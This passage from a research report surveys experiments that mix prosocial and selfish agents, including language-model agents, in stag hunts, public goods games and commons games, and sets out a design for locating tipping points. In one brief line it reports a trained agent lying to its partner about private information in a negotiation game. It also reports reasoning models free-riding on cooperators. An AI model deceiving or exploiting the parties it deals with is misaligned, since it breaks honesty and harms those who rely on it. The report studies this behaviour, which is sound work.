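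The second way was to give all five players in an episode the same reward network and select networks by the group's total return. Even with random partners, this worked about as well as sorting and as the hand-designed inequity-aversion reward. But no player could have a more selfish reward than the others in its group. The method can help a designer who controls every agent find a good reward, but it doesn't show that a prosocial minority would survive if each agent's designer could choose its reward separately.

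People sometimes keep cooperating even when others earn more by defecting. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, with a random anonymous partner in each game. A selfish player has good reason to cooperate in the early rounds with someone who will cooperate until betrayed, but that reason disappears near the end of the game. For about a week, players began defecting in earlier and earlier rounds, but then this trend levelled off. About 40% of them went on cooperating until their partner defected, although they earned less than the other players every day from the second day on. Overall cooperation stayed above 84%. In a simulation based on the experiment, cooperation among the selfish players collapsed completely if fewer than about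 10% of the population behaved in this way. That threshold applies to players who retaliate, so it doesn't carry over to agents that cooperate unconditionally. The persistent cooperators' motives also varied, with some mentioning fairness or the other player's welfare and others thinking that cooperating was in their own long-term interest.

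## Mixed populations of language-model agents

Before each move in these games, a language model receives a prompt containing the rules, some of the history and sometimes an instruction about what to value, and it replies with a move. In most of the experiments below, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during play, so the agent "learns" only by reacting to the history in its prompt. This is called *in-context* adaptation.

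The tipping calculation for stag hunts assumes that selfish learners move towards whatever earns them more. A language model might do that, but it might also follow its instructions or a habit from its training.

### Prompting, training or choosing a model

The easiest way to make a language model prosocial is to instruct it to be. A model prompted this way isn't a prosocial-reward agent, because it wasn't trained on an altered reward. If the instruction appears in every prompt and the model obeys it, the agent is closer to a committed cooperator. If the agent may rewrite the instruction, the prompt sets only its starting point. Models can also ignore moral cues. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that they often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their own payoff, even in an explicitly moral setting.

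Designers can also train the model further (fine-tuning). Training on a reward that counts what others receive produces a prosocial-reward agent, although the agent stops learning once its weights are frozen for play. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead calculated what a self-interested or a moral player would choose in a prisoner's dilemma and trained GPT-4o to reproduce those choices.

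A designer can pick a model that already tends to cooperate. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models divided into egoistic and altruistic types, and that this division held under every prompt variation.

### Whether the agents adapt to their group

Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this directly in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026). Six players each start with 40 units and have ten rounds to raise a total of 120. In each round, each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability p. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units, while contributing nothing leaves each with 40(1 − p) on average if nobody else contributes either. Reaching the target is therefore best for the group only when p is above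 one half. Above that threshold, the game resembles a stag hunt, because contributing nothing and splitting the target equally are both equilibria.

The first groups each contained six copies of one model. Agents in the Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 groups each paid about 18 to 21 units whether the risk was 10% or 90%, while Grok 4.20 agents paid about 35. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna paid even at zero risk, when payments are wasted. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered nearly ended these payments for Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced them for Qwen. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the strategy that earned more at each risk level, but their payments hardly changed.

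Huynh and colleagues then grouped one agent with five scripted partners that either never paid or always paid 4. Paying nothing is the best response to both. The table shows each model's average total payment.

| Model | Partners never pay | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
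| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The agents react to their partners, but in simple ways. Gemini's totals fit a rule of paying 2 per round until payments can no longer affect the outcome, which happens after six rounds with either kind of partner. Qwen paid more when its partners gave nothing, and both Qwen and Grok kept paying after the outcome was settled.

The researchers also mixed every pair of models, giving one model from one to five of the six seats. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target of 120, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so if the other five agents paid 2 in every round, the group finished at 118. One Grok agent had the opposite effect on five Qwen agents, and those groups reached the target in most games. Five agents that stop paying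 after nine rounds contribute 90 in total, and Grok usually paid more than the remaining 30.

A single generous agent in six can therefore rescue a group without changing how the others behave, but when there are more generous agents, the others can exploit them. In a group with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, and Gemini and Claude also contributed less than an equal share.

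In a two-player stag hunt, *NetworkGames* (2025) gave language-model agents different personalities through their prompts. The payoffs were 5 for joint hunting, 1 for joint foraging, 0 for hunting alone and 3 for foraging against a hunter, so hunting was the better choice if the partner hunted more than one-third of the time. The agents cooperated 53% of the time on average. Hunting was therefore the better reply to an average partner, and payoff-maximising learners would have moved towards full cooperation. Agents with a "feeling" personality cooperated more than those with a "thinking" one.

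### Altruistic and selfish agents on a shared lake

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) followed agents prompted to be altruistic for longer. Ten agents fish from a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock. An agent eats a fixed amount per round, saves the rest and starves if its savings fall below zero. Agents can fine one another, see how others are doing and vote on a community rule, but nobody tells them how the stock regrows.

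The growth rate was 0.2 in the harsh environment and 0.6 in the rich one. Under the growth formula, the lake can replace at most 1.5 fish per agent per round in the harsh environment and 4.5 in the rich one. Survival time is the time until the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so agents can end a run by catching too little or too much.

Gupta and colleagues began with simple rule-based agents, running each mix 100 times. In the harsh environment, all-altruist groups survived longest. In the rich environment, half-and-half groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, which sometimes caught too little to live on. The two types differed in how likely they were to punish others as well as in restraint. The parameter table gives selfish agents a much higher chance of punishing, but the text describes the reverse, so the cause of the groups' different results is unclear.

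Each language-model agent started with a short personal rule, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for a selfish agent. Each agent could then rewrite its rule every round. The researchers tested seven models in all-altruist, half-and-half and all-selfish groups, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds per condition.

In the harsh environment, altruistic groups survived longer with the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o). Groups of smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their starting rules. Across all seven models, the share of altruists had no significant effect on survival (p = 0.11), but its effect differed significantly between models (p = 0.012).

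In the rich environment, smaller models often survived longer when they started selfish, because altruists sometimes under-harvested and starved. Half-and-half groups had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, especially when it started selfish, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off near 30 rounds whatever the starting mix. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the share of altruists accounted for only 2%. The effect of the altruist share didn't differ significantly between models (p = 0.45), so these results don't confirm that starvation was mainly a problem for small models.

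The starving altruists show a risk of prompting. An instruction to hold back helps the group while fish are scarce, but an agent that follows it too closely once the stock is healthy may starve without helping anyone. An agent rewarded in training for everyone's catch would at least get a signal that the extra restraint was wasted. DeepSeek-R1's groups corrected themselves somewhat. In a published example, the rule they voted for cut effort from 1.0 to 0.6 by round 10, and by round 40 it allowed slightly more fishing and called for payments into a common pool. GPT-4o's rule fell to 0.6 more slowly and stayed there.

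Voting also affected how long groups survived. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' results survived 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions. Groups that could vote but not learn this way averaged 27 rounds, and 38 if they had started selfish. A shared rule may therefore help selfish agents more reliably than a few altruistic neighbours do.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) varied the mix of leaders in another commons. In groups of eight Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, total welfare was 216 without competitive leaders and 195 without altruistic ones. Each figure had a reported uncertainty of about 19, so the difference may be due to chance.

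### Agents of several moral types

The fishers could abandon their starting values, but the agents in *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) have fixed moral types and check each plan against their type before acting. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who share their concern for others, kin-focused agents help relatives, and selfish agents help nobody.

Each run started with two agents of each type in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their type. The main model was GPT-5-mini. The table shows how many runs still had living agents of each type at step 80.

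| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

In the baseline, kin-focused agents exploited the universal agents by accepting their help while spending their own surplus on their children. Kin-focused agents also survived most often in repeats of the baseline with Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5.

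Universal agents, which help unconditionally, did best when types were hidden. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents and refused to help them, a mistake universal agents can't make. Agents in the earlier partner-choice experiment made a similar mistake about punishers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality were the most stable. The evidence for reciprocal agents is mixed, because they survived no more often than selfish ones in the baseline. Most settings had only four runs, so surviving in three runs rather than two is weak evidence of a difference in stability. Every run started with the same mix of agents, so the study can't show how many universal agents a group needs.

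### Reasoning models as free-riders

The other agents in a mix may be models that reason at length before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in a one-round public goods game. Contributions were doubled and split equally among four players, so a contributor got back only half of what it gave.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in only 20. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash's contributions fell from 100 trials to 2 and DeepSeek's from 23 to 0, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 99 to 93. GPT-4o's contribution rate dropped to 33% when it had to work through 15 steps before choosing. The way a model is asked to reason can therefore change how often it cooperates, even though its weights stay the same.

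Li and Shirado then tested every mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, with 100 runs of ten rounds for each mix. Cooperation fell steadily as the number of o1 agents rose. GPT-4o cooperated less after playing with o1, while o1 cooperated somewhat more after playing with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each model, overall cooperation started at about 58% and ended below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740.

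In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of one model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and fines and one that didn't. Out of 20 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 on average, GPT-4o 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini 5.4. The o1-mini agents gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and the GPT-4o agents never did. But o3-mini on its medium reasoning setting contributed 11.1 tokens on average and never gave 5 or fewer, so reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding.

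A model that never contributes to a group can still preserve a shared resource when overuse hurts the model itself. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's game, but it sustained the lake longest in the rich environment. Contributing in a single round only lowers the contributor's payoff, whereas an agent that helps empty a lake may later starve.

Most of these reasoning models date from 2024 or early 2025. The 2026 studies discussed here use newer models, but none compares the same model with and without reasoning in a mixed group.

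### Training agents that resist exploitation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning. Training each agent on its own reward made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three two-player games tested, even where they had started out more cooperative.

In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins that are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. Each player has private information about who values the coins more, sends a message, and then proposes how many to take. Over many rounds, both earn the most by telling the truth and giving the coins to whoever values them more.

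| Pair | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards are prosocial-reward agents with a prosocial weight of 0.5. Replacing one agent in a greedy pair with a prosocial one raises the pair's total from 55 to 68, but the remaining greedy agent gains more than 13, so the prosocial agent earns less than the agent it replaced.

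*Advantage Alignment* avoids most of this exploitation. An agent's *advantage* is how much better things went for it than its average in comparable games. Standard training strengthens actions with a high advantage for the agent itself. This method instead weights each action by

own advantage now + constant × partner's advantage now × sum of own recent advantages,

where older advantages count for less. If the agent has recently done well, training strengthens actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, training strengthens actions that hurt its partner. The method works like a prosocial weight that turns negative after bad treatment, and the trained agents learned to retaliate and then forgive.

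Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a selfish learner against them. The learner learned to cooperate because that earned it the most. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training, a selfish learner became exploitative and sometimes lied about which hand was higher. Prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

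The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different base model, Olmo3 7B, failed. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training. The experiments had only two players, so each trained agent made up half the group.

### When users copy the models that earn more

Users can switch away from a cooperative model even if the model never changes. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if users copied higher earners. With six users, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever pays least earns the most within a group. At 90% risk, the group reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if users picked a model at random. With 30 users in randomly formed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and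 high risk, because a low payer then also loses out when its own group fails and others succeed.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied the size of the groups that played together and found the opposite effect. They told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either collective or selfish strategies, turned these into code and simulated users copying whatever earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total reward was low. This may be partly because the public goods game doubled contributions at every group size, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

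Older models also differed. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that cooperation in a giving game rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) started some populations of twelve with eight aggressive agents. With GPT-4o and the default prompt, about two-thirds of these populations became entirely aggressive, the share that copying at random would produce.

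### Which studies could locate a tipping point

| Study | Group size | Mixes tested | Runs per mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | 2 | One trained agent in a pair | 8 training runs |
| Li and Shirado | 4 | Every mix of GPT-4o and o1 | 100 |
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | Every mix of two models | 10 at each risk level |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 at the start | One | 4 or 8 per setting |
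| Gupta and colleagues | 10 | 0%, 50% and 100% altruists | 10 per model and environment |
| Willis and colleagues | 4, 16, 64 and 256 | Every mix of collective and selfish strategies | 200 |

Only Willis and colleagues vary the share finely in large groups. With 256 agents, each step changes it by 0.4 percentage points. Each step is 25 points in Li and Shirado's groups and about 17 in Huynh and colleagues' groups. Both of these studies also mix models rather than adding prosocial agents to selfish ones. The GPT-6-Luna experiment described with the Schelling diagrams mixed prompted cooperators and defectors in groups of five, but ran each mix only three times.

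Even the most fine-grained of these sweeps doesn't include a stag hunt. One of its games pays everyone a bonus if at least half the group contributes. A selfish agent gains by contributing only if the group is exactly one contributor short of that threshold. Total reward would jump once half the group was prosocial, even if no selfish agent changed its behaviour, so a sudden rise in reward would not by itself show that selfish agents had started to cooperate.

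*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a stag hunt with ten agents. A successful hunt pays each hunter 20 and foraging pays 12, but the hunt fails unless all ten join. If the others decide independently, hunting is worthwhile only if each is at least 94% likely to hunt. The study varies the information agents receive, not the number of prosocial agents.

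## Testing a mix before relying on it

Few of the experiments so far varied the number of altered agents in small steps or repeated each mix often enough to locate a tipping point, so a designer who needs to know the tipping point for a particular game has to measure it.

### A design with ten agents

Suppose ten agents play the stag hunt from the running example, splitting at random into five pairs each round. Prosocial agents weight their own reward and their current partner's equally. Each prosocial agent replaces a selfish learner, so the group always has ten members.

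It helps to write down predictions before training. Hunting is the better choice for a selfish learner if at least seven of the other nine agents hunt, and for a prosocial-reward agent if at least four do. The table gives the smallest number of altered agents that should lead the whole group to hunt. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Starting condition | Prosocial-reward agents needed | Committed cooperators needed |
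|---|---|---|
| All learners act at random | 7 | 4 |
| All learners already forage | Even 10 are too few | 7 |
| Altered agents trained first, selfish learners act at random | 4 | 4 |

The designer then trains groups with every number of prosocial agents from 0 to 10, under all three starting conditions. The groups with none provide a baseline for selfish learners, and the groups with ten test whether the altered reward works at all. If ten prosocial agents that start at random don't learn to hunt, the problem is in the reward or the learning method, and using fewer prosocial agents probably won't help.

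Training should continue well past the point where behaviour seems to settle. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) paired learners with an agent that always cooperates. When the agents were free to cut ties, cooperation fell after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered. Cardillo and Masuda found that committed cooperators make hawk-dove and prisoner's dilemma populations take longer to settle, so a slow decline could look like lasting cooperation in a short test.

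At the end of each run, the designer checks how often the agents hunted in, say, the last tenth of the rounds. A run with at least 90% hunting counts as joint hunting, one with at most 10% as joint foraging, and anything else as a split. The designer should report the share of runs in each class, because different outcomes can produce the same mean. A mean hunting rate of 50% could come from half the runs ending in joint hunting and half in joint foraging, which gives an average reward of 1.5 per agent. It could also come from every run ending with five hunters and five foragers, which gives 0.67, less than if everyone foraged.

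### How many runs

Suppose one mix leads to joint hunting in 30% of runs and another in 60%. With n runs of each, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error (its typical distance from the true difference) of

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n) = √(0.45 / n).

With ten runs of each mix, the standard error of the difference is 21 percentage points, so the true gap of 30 points is only 1.4 standard errors. The better mix would tie with or lose to the worse one about 12% of the time. A difference usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table shows roughly how often a test would reach that threshold.

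| Runs of each mix | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 points | 29% |
| 20 | 15 points | 52% |
| 40 | 11 points | 81% |
| 50 | 9 points | 89% |

Forty runs of each mix is therefore a reasonable minimum, and 50 leaves some margin. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 45% versus 60%, with the same 80% chance of success takes many more runs, about 170 of each mix.

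Running each of the eleven mixes 50 times from each of three starting conditions takes 1,650 runs. That requires little compute in a two-action game but a lot in Harvest. A plan with fewer runs is to test each combination ten times (330 runs), find the four mixes where the outcome seems to change, and give each of those 50 new runs per starting condition (600 more). The new runs matter because the designer chose those four mixes based on their first results, which may have been luck.

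### Comparison groups

A mix may work for reasons other than its prosocial rewards. If a mix fails, replacing the prosocial-reward agents with the same number of committed cooperators helps show why. If only the committed cooperators shift the group to cooperation, the prosocial-reward agents probably stopped cooperating before the selfish learners had responded. If neither kind does, there may be too few of them, or the selfish learners may have no incentive to cooperate. Committed cooperators are easy to program in a two-action game, but for Harvest or Cleanup the designer has to train and freeze them, as researchers did for the empirical Schelling diagrams.

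Agents fixed to play tit-for-tat are another useful comparison in repeated games. In the 2023 study, learners that couldn't fully cut ties exploited partners that always cooperated, and cooperation collapsed. Most runs with tit-for-tat partners ended in mutual cooperation.

If the game lets agents fine one another, the designer should also test the same altered agents without that ability. If their effect disappears, it depended on their punishing others. Ideally, the designer should disable fining only for the altered agents. Disabling it for everyone also changes how the selfish learners treat one another, so that version needs its own baseline with no altered agents. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues report no test without fining for their single envious agent in Harvest.

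Language-model agents may influence one another through argument instead of fines. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-14B on examples of persuasive arguments for cooperation. They placed it in teams of five that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another team, discussing and then voting on each move. One trained agent among four ordinary ones raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%. With four trained agents, the rate was 98% when they could argue and 50% when they could only announce their votes.

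Hsing and colleagues conclude that persuasion spreads cooperation. But the 50% figure is puzzling, because four reliable cooperators in a team of five win every vote. It may be the average of one team that always cooperated and one that always defected, which would also explain why the two teams' combined score was zero. If so, the silent agents still controlled their own team.

### A diverse group of selfish learners

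Altered agents also make a group more varied, and variety alone can change what selfish learners do. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where an agent that cooperates gives up half as much as its partner gains. Each agent has one probability of cooperating when its partner has just cooperated (reciprocity) and another when its partner has just defected (forgiveness). Both start at random values. At each step, every agent plays all the others and shifts its two probabilities in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest. Its *learning rate* sets how far they shift.

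When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population approached *generous tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates almost always after its partner cooperates and, in this game, about half the time after its partner defects. Payoffs were close to the best possible, even though each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff.

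An agent gains by cooperating more often only if its partner responds strongly enough. With these payoffs, the partner's reciprocity must exceed its forgiveness by more than one half. At the random start, the two are equal on average, so every agent lowers both. Fast learners soon reach almost unconditional defection. By the time slow learners have changed much, the population is defecting so often that they can increase their earnings fastest by becoming less forgiving, which hardly lowers their reciprocity. The slow learners that started with high reciprocity therefore keep most of it, and the others eventually gain by cooperating with them.

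Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates once all the agents had become unforgiving. A population that had learned at varied rates still reached cooperation if its members then switched to the same sufficiently low rate, while one that had learned at a uniform rate still ended in defection after switching to varied rates. The outcome depended on whether highly reciprocal agents had survived the early phase.

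A test should therefore include ten selfish learners with the same variety of learning rates as the mixed group. If they do equally well, the altered rewards aren't needed. This comparison needs many runs too, because some of Wolfe and Plotkin's groups of ten reached cooperation and others didn't. Their groups of 1,000 behaved almost identically from run to run. Random noise in learning can have the same effect as varied rates, so both groups should also have the same amount of noise. Wolfe and Plotkin suggest that varied learning rates might also help in coordination games such as the stag hunt, but they didn't test this.

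### What to measure

The most direct measure of influence is how often the selfish learners cooperate, compared with selfish learners in groups that have no altered agents. If five prosocial agents hunt and five selfish learners forage, the group's hunting rate is 50%, but the selfish learners' rate is zero. Hsing and colleagues counted how often ordinary teammates changed their votes during discussion. With one trained agent, 61 votes moved towards cooperation and 28 moved away.

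The designer should measure earnings using the game's own payoffs, not the altered training reward, and report them separately for each type of agent. In the five-and-five split, hunters earn 0.33 per round and foragers earn 1. A single average would hide that the prosocial agents bear the whole loss.

*Collective return* is the sum of what all the agents earn in the game. It can rise while most agents get nothing, as in McKee and colleagues' altruistic populations, so they also report the median agent's return and an equality score. For N agents with returns R, the score is

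1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N × total return).

Four invented groups of ten show what each measure misses:

| Returns | Collective return | Median | Lowest | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent earns 20 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Two earn 110, eight earn nothing | 220 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Six earn 30, four earn nothing | 180 | 30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Each agent earns 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

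Collective return ranks the second group highest, although two of its agents take everything. The median ranks the third group highest, although four of its agents get nothing. Equality gives the rich first group and the poor last group the same score. Its formula also stops working when fines make returns negative. If nine agents earn 0 and one loses 10, the formula gives 1.9, although the score should never exceed 1.

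*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also reports the lowest individual return and *Nash welfare*, which is based on the product of all the returns and so falls to zero if one agent gets nothing. The most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. In the paper's version of Harvest, agents that could see one another's true rewards had the highest collective return, but almost all the extra reward went to one agent.

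For Harvest, it is also useful to record the number of apples eaten, separately from the reward lost to fines, and the average time step at which agents receive rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues use this average to measure sustainability. It is about 500 when a group harvests steadily over 1,000 steps, and about 100 or less when a group strips the map in the first 200.

### Removing the prosocial agents

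Once a group cooperates reliably, the designer can switch the prosocial agents to a selfish reward and let everyone keep learning. Joint hunting in a stag hunt should last because it is an equilibrium among selfish agents, but any cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should disappear.

The agents must keep exploring after the switch. Otherwise, the group could look stable only because no agent has tried defecting. In Cardillo and Masuda's imitation model, a population of cooperators keeps cooperating even in the prisoner's dilemma because there is no defector to copy, but a single defector can start the collapse of cooperation.

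Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran a closely related experiment in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*. A planning agent outside the game learned to give two selfish learners extra rewards and punishments so that they would cooperate. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and trained the learners for another 4,000. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

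| Game | Never any planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

Results in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma matched theory. Results in chicken varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in chicken, so cooperation may still have been declining when the 53.8% was measured. The experiment removed outside incentives but left both players in place, so it is closer to changing the agents' reward than to removing agents from the group.

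Removing agents is a harder test. If untrained learners that act at random replace seven prosocial agents at once, each of the three remaining selfish learners sees, on average, about 5.5 of the other nine agents hunt. Hunting breaks even at six, so the group should drift back to foraging, even though joint hunting is still an equilibrium. With five replacements, the average is 6.5 and hunting should continue. Replacing agents one at a time, and letting each newcomer learn before the next arrives, should also keep the group hunting. Deleting agents without replacing them would confound the result, because smaller groups face an easier problem in games like Harvest.

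Hsing and colleagues replaced their trained agents with ordinary ones after teams had reached stable cooperation. They concluded that the remaining agents had not fully internalised the norm. Each agent's prompt kept only the previous round's result, not the earlier arguments, so the trained agents had few ways to keep influencing the others after being replaced.

### Introducing unfamiliar partners

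Selfish learners may have adapted to the particular agents they trained with. To check for this, the designer can move learners from a hunting group into groups with prosocial agents from other runs, then into groups with foragers. A hunting group should keep hunting with two foraging newcomers, since each hunter still sees seven of the other nine agents hunt. With four newcomers, each hunter sees only five others hunt, and the group should start to forage. The designer should test learners both frozen, to see what they have already learned, and still adapting, to see how quickly they recover.

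Changing the training partners and the test partners separately shows which of the two matters. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) measured how strongly cooperators clustered. Those trained only with other cooperators scored 24.7. Those trained alongside defectors scored 11.0 even when the defectors were absent from the test, so the training had changed what they learned. Bringing the defectors back lowered the score to 7.9. The score dropped in every run, but there was no detectable change in welfare.

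Hsing and colleagues tested their trained Qwen agents in teams with two unfamiliar models, running each combination five times. Across three versions of the game, one trained agent raised average cooperation from about 65% to 92% in teams of Llama-3.1-8B agents. Teams of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B agents started at 36–46% and reached 52–79%, with large variation between runs. In a trading simulation they had never seen, the trained agents completed 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. But all 100 agents in the trained population had been trained, so this result doesn't show that a few trained agents can influence unfamiliar partners.

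### Failure signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A group made up entirely of prosocial-reward agents still forages | The prosocial weight is too low for the starting condition, or the agents never learned how to hunt | Raise the weight, or add a training phase that makes hunting easy to discover |
| Committed cooperators tip the group but prosocial-reward agents don't | The prosocial-reward agents stop cooperating too soon | Train them before the selfish learners start to adapt |
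| Some runs end in joint hunting and others in joint foraging | The mix is close to a tipping point | Add prosocial agents, or soften the penalty for hunting alone |
| Selfish learners cooperate less than they do without altered agents | They are exploiting the prosocial agents | Use agents that cooperate conditionally, or let agents choose partners |
| The effect disappears without fining | The altered agents work as punishers | Keep the fines, but make them smaller and count what they destroy |
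| Collective return rises but the median or lowest return doesn't | A few agents take most of the reward | Vary the agents' target angles, or use a group reward that favours the worst-off |
| The same agents do the costly work in every episode | The altered reward ignores earlier episodes | Discount the gains of agents that have been ahead in the past, which spread the work in one of Mohamed and colleagues' games |
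| A selfish group with varied learning rates does equally well | Variety, not concern for others, produces the cooperation | Vary the learning rates and leave the rewards alone |
| Cooperation ends when the prosocial agents leave | Selfish learners have no lasting reason to cooperate, or too many agents left at once | Keep the prosocial agents or other incentives in the first case, and replace agents gradually in the second |
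| Cooperation fails with unfamiliar partners | The learners adapted to particular partners | Change the groups during training and include some defectors |
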